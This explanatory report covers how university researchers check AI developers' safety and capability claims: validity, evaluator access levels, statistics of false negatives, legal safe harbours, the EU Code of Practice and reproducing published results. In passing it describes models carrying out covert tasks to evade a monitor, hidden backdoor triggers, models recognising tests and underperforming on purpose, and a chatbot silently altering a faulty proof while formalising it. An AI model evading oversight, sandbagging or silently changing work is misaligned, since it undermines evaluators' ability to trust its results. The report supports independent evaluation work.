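# How university researchers check the safety and capability claims of AI companies and governments

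## What kinds of claims are made about AI, and who checks them?

AI companies and governments publish claims about what AI systems can do and how safe they are. A company that releases a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually publishes the model's test scores and a judgement that the model is safe enough to release. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that models need testing because it is hard to predict which tasks they will be able to do. The company that built the model usually does most of the testing and keeps most of the evidence. In an independent evaluation, someone else chooses the methods, interprets the results and publishes them, without undue influence from the company or government being examined or from whoever supplies the resources.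 University researchers do some of this work, alongside non-profits, government institutes and commercial firms.

On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low".

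A reader who has only the card's summary learns little from that sentence, because it gives no probability for either word. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, explains the reasoning. Its argument consists of eight numbered claims, several of which are themselves judgements of likelihood, for example that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, although it believed that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The "low" that readers saw in September was therefore a considered judgement. The same word had appeared by mistake in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Fable 5, until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document.

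Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the September model itself. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access for ten business days and used that time to study a different question: how far the model could automate AI research.

### Descriptive and normative claims

Anthropic's "low" is what Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call a normative claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, their position paper from Oxford, is addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences. A normative claim gives a verdict, such as that a model is safe enough or its safeguards are adequate, while a descriptive claim reports a result, such as a test score. Since the same sentence can often pass for either, the group proposes counting a claim as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses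 it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a danger threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. A score never used in this way stays descriptive. The group also wants its standards to cover any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as unaided cyberattack, whatever the results, so that authors can't avoid scrutiny by leaving the conclusion unstated.

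OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which appeared on the same day as Anthropic's card, contains both kinds of claim. OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's own safety policy. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also stated that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. An outsider with the same prompts and grading could test the percentage. Judging whether the safeguards are sufficient also requires deciding how much refusal is enough, and OpenAI did not explain why failing to refuse about one request in twelve was acceptable. OpenAI also screens traffic with classifiers and monitors the model's actions, but the announcement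 gives no success rates for the screening, and OpenAI left the details to a system card that it would publish later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, has complained about the same missing premise at Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agreed that misalignment risk remained low for the company's November model, but objected that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He wanted to know what higher number would have triggered its next biological-weapons threshold.

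Claims about capability also differ in how far an outsider can test them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and had helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a computer can verify every step, so anyone with the file can check the proof, though not how long it took to produce. Outsiders cannot check whether the migrations were infeasible without the model, because they have no way to find out what Anthropic's engineers could have managed alone.

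Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish five types of safety claim and list the artefacts a checker would need for each, such as prompts, scoring rules and model versions. The examples in the table are shortened from theirs.

| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public benchmark | Prompts, judging procedure, scoring rubric, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
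| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Training set-up, reward model (which scores answers during training), test pipeline, the model before this training | Reward model and pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no extra help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the test set | Protocol and reasons for the threshold |
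| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version | Jailbreaks and rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, methods, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A precise method, independent access, testers from outside the company |

Three of the five examples are plain percentages. By the authors' rule, these would be descriptive until a developer used them to justify something, though elsewhere in the paper the authors class a HarmBench score as normative outright. The risk-card summary comes closest to Anthropic's "low" and is the hardest to rerun, because no single test produced it. The last column is the authors' general characterisation of the field, not a count of documents, but it fits their wider complaint that the highest-stakes claims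 tend to be the least reproducible.

### Three questions to ask of a claim

A descriptive result can also mislead when someone claims more than it shows. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

The first question is whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A test can directly measure a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, but can provide only indirect evidence of a construct, which is an abstract quality such as intelligence. Arithmetic scores may be enough evidence for someone to use a model as a calculator. To call the model intelligent based on the same scores, they would also need an argument that the scores track intelligence.

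For the match between test and claim, the authors look at five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended quality, and not something else such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the testers have considered what happens when people interpret and use the results, including whether some groups lose out.

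The paper's worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. If a model scores well, the narrowest claim is that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. The paper finds this mostly supported, since experts curated the questions and performance carries over to other graduate-level tests. A broader claim is that the model can answer specialised questions across scientific fields. That needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and because a multiple-choice format may miss deeper analysis. The broadest claim is that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, which the paper finds largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to test several types of reasoning, compare the results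 with independent reasoning benchmarks, and show that the ability extends to areas such as logic puzzles or philosophy.

The brief describes its scoring as subjective, and careful readers could disagree about when a claim "needs more evidence". GPQA has also lost some prominence since the brief appeared. Anthropic's June 2026 card has a section on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions, but the September card does not.

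The same questions apply to Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe is "low". That risk is a construct, since nobody can measure it directly. Anthropic tested something much narrower. In one evaluation, LinuxArena, the model tries to carry out a covert task without a monitoring system catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its extended reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly more capable of undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when the company deployed it. That may well be right, but an outsider who reproduced these percentages would still have to judge the argument that leads from them to "low".

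### Benchmarks, red teams and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester gives the tasks to a model and grades its answers with an answer key or, for open-ended work, has another model grade them against a rubric. GPQA has an answer key, and anyone with the questions and access to a model can run it. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic benchmark, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to diagnose a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Outsiders can question that figure, but they cannot run the test because it uses the company's private records.

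In a red-team exercise, experts try to make a model produce harmful responses, a practice Sherwood News compares to crash-testing cars. Unlike a fixed exam, the exercise lets testers adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. Two teams therefore rarely run exactly the same exercise, and a clean result depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they had. When Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, that finding depends on how thorough the search was as well as on the model itself.

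When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests and safeguards in a system card. Anthropic's June card is more than 300 pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, child safety, the model's honesty and dozens of capability benchmarks. The developer chooses what goes in the card and can revise it afterwards. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) amended its card for GPT-6 Astra to note that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and put results from the updated evaluations in an appendix. In June, Anthropic corrected its account of one benchmark after describing a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests. A checker therefore has to record which version of a card a claim came from.

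Comparisons in system cards also need careful reading. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so figures shown side by side may come from different testers. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer" than its own earlier model in higher-risk scenarios, but that comparison does not show whether either model is safe enough.

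Checking a claim can mean reproducing it, replicating it or auditing the organisation behind it. To reproduce a GPQA score, a researcher runs the same questions on the same model version, with the same prompts and grading, and sees whether the score is the same. To replicate the claim behind the score, the researcher uses new materials or methods, such as fresh questions with open-ended answers. Reproduction can expose a mistake or an undisclosed choice in the original test, but a test that measures the wrong thing may still produce the same score. An audit is broader, because the auditor compares an organisation's records and conduct with a stated standard, such as a company's own rule about when a model is too dangerous to release. METR noted that its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so it was an evaluation rather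 than an audit in this sense.

### Who does the checking

A third-party evaluator can be anyone outside the developer, and its assessment may combine the developer's evidence with its own. The non-profit METR, for example, assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from Anthropic's material, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and added a small number of its own tests. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their gains when they reported, in a survey about an earlier model, becoming roughly four times as productive. METR could not disclose one of its sources, so readers cannot check that part of the evidence.

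Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the June model's cyber abilities and behaviour, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In a Lawfare discussion, Christina Knight traced the US institute to a Biden administration executive order and argued that the most general models needed more research than companies and academics were already doing. Commercial firms also take part. Gray Swan supplied a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads.

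AI companies ask outsiders to do different kinds of work. OpenAI distinguishes between independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field. Reviewers of the methods can find a flaw in the company's reasoning without producing new test results.

Demand for AI evaluation is growing. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) describes evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit AI systems for the companies that make them, and reports that California and dozens of countries want to make such audits mandatory. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the field's independence.

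University researchers have different incentives. They normally decide what to publish, and their careers depend more on publishing than on keeping clients. Universities have no competing model to sell, although their researchers may hold company grants or hope for company jobs. Academic work also usually goes through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and can reject it or demand changes, though they seldom rerun the experiments. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI companies submit their most significant technical work to the NeurIPS conference because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. They concede that the pool of people qualified to review frontier safety claims is small and overlaps with the companies under review. For sensitive evidence, they propose a confidential panel of unaffiliated academics and government-institute staff, whose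 members would step aside if they had collaborated with the submitting party in the previous five years. This rule would reduce conflicts of interest but presumably also shrink the pool of reviewers.

The cost of computing is a more ordinary obstacle. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), benchmarks that accurately measure models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive as larger tests use more computing power. A university group that pays for its tests from a fixed grant has little money to cover the increase.

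Publication is also slow. NeurIPS takes submissions in the spring and meets in December. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 9 June and 9 November 2026, so a paper about Fable 5 could easily appear after all four later models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 only three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, and again rated misalignment risk as "low", citing the August report.

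People on short contracts also do much of the work. The Stanford brief had four authors, including one who was a postdoctoral associate and another who was a PhD candidate when it appeared. Posts like these last a few years at most, but someone has to correct a benchmark's questions and rerun it for as long as companies quote its scores.

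## How much access do university researchers get, and what does limited access hide?

A university researcher who has no agreement with an AI company has much the same access to its models as a paying customer. The researcher waits for the release, then sends prompts and reads the replies. The company's safety filters stay on, a rate limit restricts how many prompts the researcher can send in a given period, and the terms of service may forbid attempts to make the model misbehave.

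### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access along three dimensions: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to evaluate it.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. The outputs may include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company may also supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It also lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations (the numbers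 that pass through the network as it runs) and gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output).

Companies differ in how much they tell evaluators about the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the company's own test results and its safeguards. A company may only confirm that its internal results do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI did for METR in 2025, or it may hand over full reports and transcripts. The time evaluators get varies just as widely. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

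The authors combine the three dimensions into access levels, which they call AL1, AL2 and AL3.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What evaluators can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Mostly obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with token probabilities and fine-tuning | Substantial, including how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Abilities that further training brings out, more precise failure rates, weak points in safeguards |
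| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Harmful behaviour that prompts alone miss, including deliberate underperformance on tests |

An ordinary customer account falls below AL1 because the filters are on and it gives no access to a helpful-only version of the model. METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, half the AL1 minimum of 20. The paper that sets this minimum also states that AL1 evaluators lack the time to design their own tests, which is hard to reconcile with giving them 20 business days.

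They consider AL2 feasible today, since companies have at various times offered outsiders fine-tuning, token probabilities and control over sampling. The case for AL3 is less certain because, when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. The evidence for it came from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. A model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. An evaluator who has read the whole training set but can only send prompts may still never find the trigger. Similarly, an evaluator who is given a large set of internal documents but only a week is unlikely to get through them.

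### How limited access produces false negatives

A false negative occurs when evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has. Refusals are a common cause. If a model declines to plan a cyberattack, a tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether it is able to, and an attacker who later finds a jailbreak will get whatever help it can give. A helpful-only version, which is trained without refusals, gives the tester an answer to grade. With fine-tuning access, the tester can also train the model on the task and so get closer to the most it can do.

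Limited access can also hide rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sends the same prompt 300 times has a 97% chance of never seeing it. A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate the 1 in 10,000 figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. This avoids a great deal of sampling, but it works only for an answer whose exact wording the tester has specified.

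Most university researchers have to judge a model by counting its failures, and a test with no failures proves less than it seems to. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate close to 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a million uses, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure, which is more than rate limits and costs allow most university groups to run.

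Even the 1% limit holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten questions, each worded thirty ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the tester has effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of use the tester sampled. If 5% of real conversations are in a language the tester never tried, and the model fails in 40% of them, the overall failure rate is 2%. That is 20,000 failures a day, twice the supposed maximum. More trials in English would never reveal this. Outside researchers have found that safeguards can indeed fail in languages with little training data. Attackers make the sample even less representative, because they look for prompts that work and then reuse them.

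A developer that knows the test can also deliberately make the sample unlike real use. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. An AI company usually knows when evaluators are at work and controls the system they are testing, so it could give them a different version from the one it sells without needing to detect the test. A model may also recognise a test without the company intending it to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this possibility about the low deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

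### Account bans and the law

Researchers who look hard for failures risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work of finding jailbreaks, and allowed the companies to close accounts or sue. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, after he and a colleague reported that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

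Some companies ran researcher access programmes, which gave approved applicants free credits or deeper access. Applicants often heard nothing back, and the authors had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. They also described colleagues who chose milder attacks, or shared findings only with friends, because they did not know what a company would tolerate. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. It leaves out anyone the companies' terms deterred altogether, so it cannot show how much research never happened.

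The group proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not ban these researchers' accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. Researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' data and normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. Universities could approve their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan already managed outside access to Meta's social-media data. The group conceded that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few friendly universities.

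More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. According to the authors' post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft, but its scope remained unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. That finding came from the same review of policies, so it does not show what the companies did after the letter.

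Researchers also sought an exemption from copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures controlling access to copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. A petitioner requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and academics and security groups asked the Office to extend it to other kinds of harmful output. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, supported enabling the research. The government refused the exemption in October 2024.

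The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives two reasons against an exemption. First, the barriers come from companies' control over services they host themselves, so an exemption would not remove them. The Office cited the safe harbour paper, which admits that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. Second, common research methods, such as opening a new account after a ban or writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards, probably do not count as bypassing an access control. The Office added that its finding about accounts was "not an approval of this conduct".

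The refusal therefore helped researchers a little. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law noted that anyone threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 for these methods could now cite the Office's reasoning. But researchers still had no exemption, and they also faced risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten proposed classes of exemption. Unless the Office changes its view of the cause, an exemption would not help a researcher whose account has been closed.

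Voluntary protection has grown since then. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. These promises cover only systems the organisation owns or controls. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement named no company that had adopted the new terms.

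The leading developers' own programmes remained narrower. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate OpenAI programme for work on safety and misuse, and anyone can report security flaws to OpenAI for a reward. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects testing whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks researchers to coordinate with the company before they publish. These terms suit someone who has found a way into a company's servers better than they suit a university study of how often a model gives harmful advice, because such a study needs many harmful replies and may find no single bug to report.

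The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has gone further than the United States in setting out what outside evaluators should receive. Developers that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They may skip this if they have already shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if they have made reasonable efforts and found no suitable evaluator. They must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. The Code's examples include activations,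 gradients, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, past test results and a computing budget. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

University groups can qualify because the Code accepts academic as well as professional expertise. But the developer arranges the evaluation, so the Code does not give every researcher a right to test.

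The Code requires "appropriate" access, a term that is open to interpretation and can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they accept that others may read the text differently. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

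In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these provisions with what companies had done for particular models, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Company and model | Deepest access for outside evaluators | Longest period before release | Publication by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks | Free for tests of the released model; company approval for pre-release tests |
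| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports internally |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Free after release |

None of the four reported giving evaluators activations or gradients. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not mentioned any outside evaluation of the models in the comparison. xAI's answer of five weeks, or 25 business days, conflicts with Charnock and colleagues, who found no company that had allowed more than 20. Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, and xAI was describing its own conduct, so neither source is conclusive.

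Anthropic said its outside evaluators used settings under which it kept no record of their prompts, which would meet one of the Code's conditions. METR's access to Mythos 5.1 suggests that evaluators still had little time in 2026. This may not have breached the Code, which allows shorter periods for some evaluations.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have commercial reasons for limiting outsiders' access. By early 2025 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies its weights gets the model without paying to train it. Researchers have even used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's internal structure. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another.

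Misuse is another reason to limit access. A helpful-only model will assist with a cyberattack if a dishonest evaluator asks it to, and a leaked description of the safeguards would help people get around them. Training data can contain users' private messages or posts, which privacy law may forbid a company to share. Bucknall and colleagues add that companies have a less creditable motive for keeping training data secret, because secrecy makes it harder for copyright owners to sue.

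Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. Evaluators could run deeper tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work on site under supervision. Contracts, temporary accounts and activity logs would add protection. Most of these measures are routine in other industries, but Charnock and colleagues offer no trial showing that the measures would stop a determined thief of model weights. The measures would also take up staff time, and a longer evaluation can delay a release.

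### Keeping both the model and the test private

Logging an evaluator's queries protects the developer, but it also lets the developer see the test questions. If those questions were meant to be secret, they could end up in the next model's training data. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. If the developer learns how the evaluator scores answers, it can also tune the model to that score without making it any safer.

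Bucknall and colleagues use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where a model's owner and its evaluator each need something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to see the model's activations, which the owner wants to keep private. The owner may also need to read the evaluator's private prompts to make sure that nobody is misusing the model.

Most outside tests run on the developer's computers, so the developer could record them. Some companies promise to keep no data, but evaluators can't verify this. For this reason, ARC-AGI's makers tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark and held back the fully private set.

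A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without revealing the data inside to the machine's operator. An evaluator could run questions on a company's model there, and both sides would see only the scores, not each other's data. Researchers demonstrated a version in 2024, but it could run only benchmarks, the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture, and all the parties had to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could show that a company had run the agreed model. So far, their designers have assumed that the company can see the whole audit. A trusted intermediary who could see everything on both sides would need no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control and agree on whom to trust.

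Developers could take two simpler steps sooner. They could give each version of a model a unique, arbitrary label, so that evaluators could state which version they had tested. Until someone built a cryptographic check, buyers would still have to trust the developer that they were getting the tested version. Developers could also share token probabilities with evaluators under contract.

When evaluators hide their tests from developers by keeping them secret, other researchers cannot criticise the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators whose work must stay secret. Secrecy may also weaken the tests, because developers may know best how to bring out a model's abilities. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods in advance.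 Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell evaluators more about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows.

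## Can outsiders reproduce a developer's published results?

Outsiders can check some of an AI company's results without using the model. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture in theoretical computer science. The conjecture is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding a way to set *n* variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so a better method can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows roughly as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Divided by *n*, this falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any fixed *c* above zero, which contradicts the hypothesis.

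### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so outsiders need not trust OpenAI or its model. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Anthropic had released its own. OpenAI had also arranged for three academics to study its argument, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis.

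Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what the company announced. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien in Vienna did this within a day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). He found that the Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in the written paper. He also used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does more than try every combination, a figure the paper had not given. The input needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The hypothesis is therefore false, but nobody will solve a practical problem faster with this algorithm. Szeider needed only public documents and a short Python script, which he posted so that others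 could check his arithmetic.

A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that someone may code a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. Even with the right theorem, the formal proof may not follow the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot quietly corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

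Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and proves its bound differently. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but argue that the Lean file supports the theorem and that the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether OpenAI has settled the problem, but it matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma.

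### The enzyme dispute

A Lean file also doesn't record how much help the AI had. The lack of such a record became the centre of a dispute in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery by Claude agents working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technology, was also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA.

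Outside biologists can examine Anthropic's reported discovery directly. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had catalogued the pattern. Other researchers can look for it in the same DNA sequences, search the literature for earlier descriptions and run experiments to learn what it does. Anthropic says its function is still unknown, and one biologist objected in a widely shared post that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

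Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist linked to the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had already found the pattern and had been discussing its unpublished work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why* (2026).

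To settle that, an outsider would need the instructions Anthropic's scientists wrote, the searches they abandoned and some record of who decided to look near this enzyme, all of which Anthropic holds. Mestre's chat history could show what he told Claude and when, but not what happened to the text afterwards. Ordinary laboratory work may clarify the biology within a year or two, but the claim of "high-level direction" could still be as hard to test as it was when announced.

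### Why a rerun gives a different score

Most numbers in a system card are easier to check than the claim about guidance but harder to check than a Lean proof. An outsider can run the same benchmark on the same model and get a different score for ordinary reasons.

A company can update a model without changing its name, so outsiders may be testing a different version from the one the developer tested. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and a tester who leaves it on medium may get a much lower score than one who chooses high. Prompts also affect scores. A correct answer in the wrong format can get no credit, and on long tasks some models stop too early unless the instructions discourage it. Access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, can make an otherwise impossible task routine.

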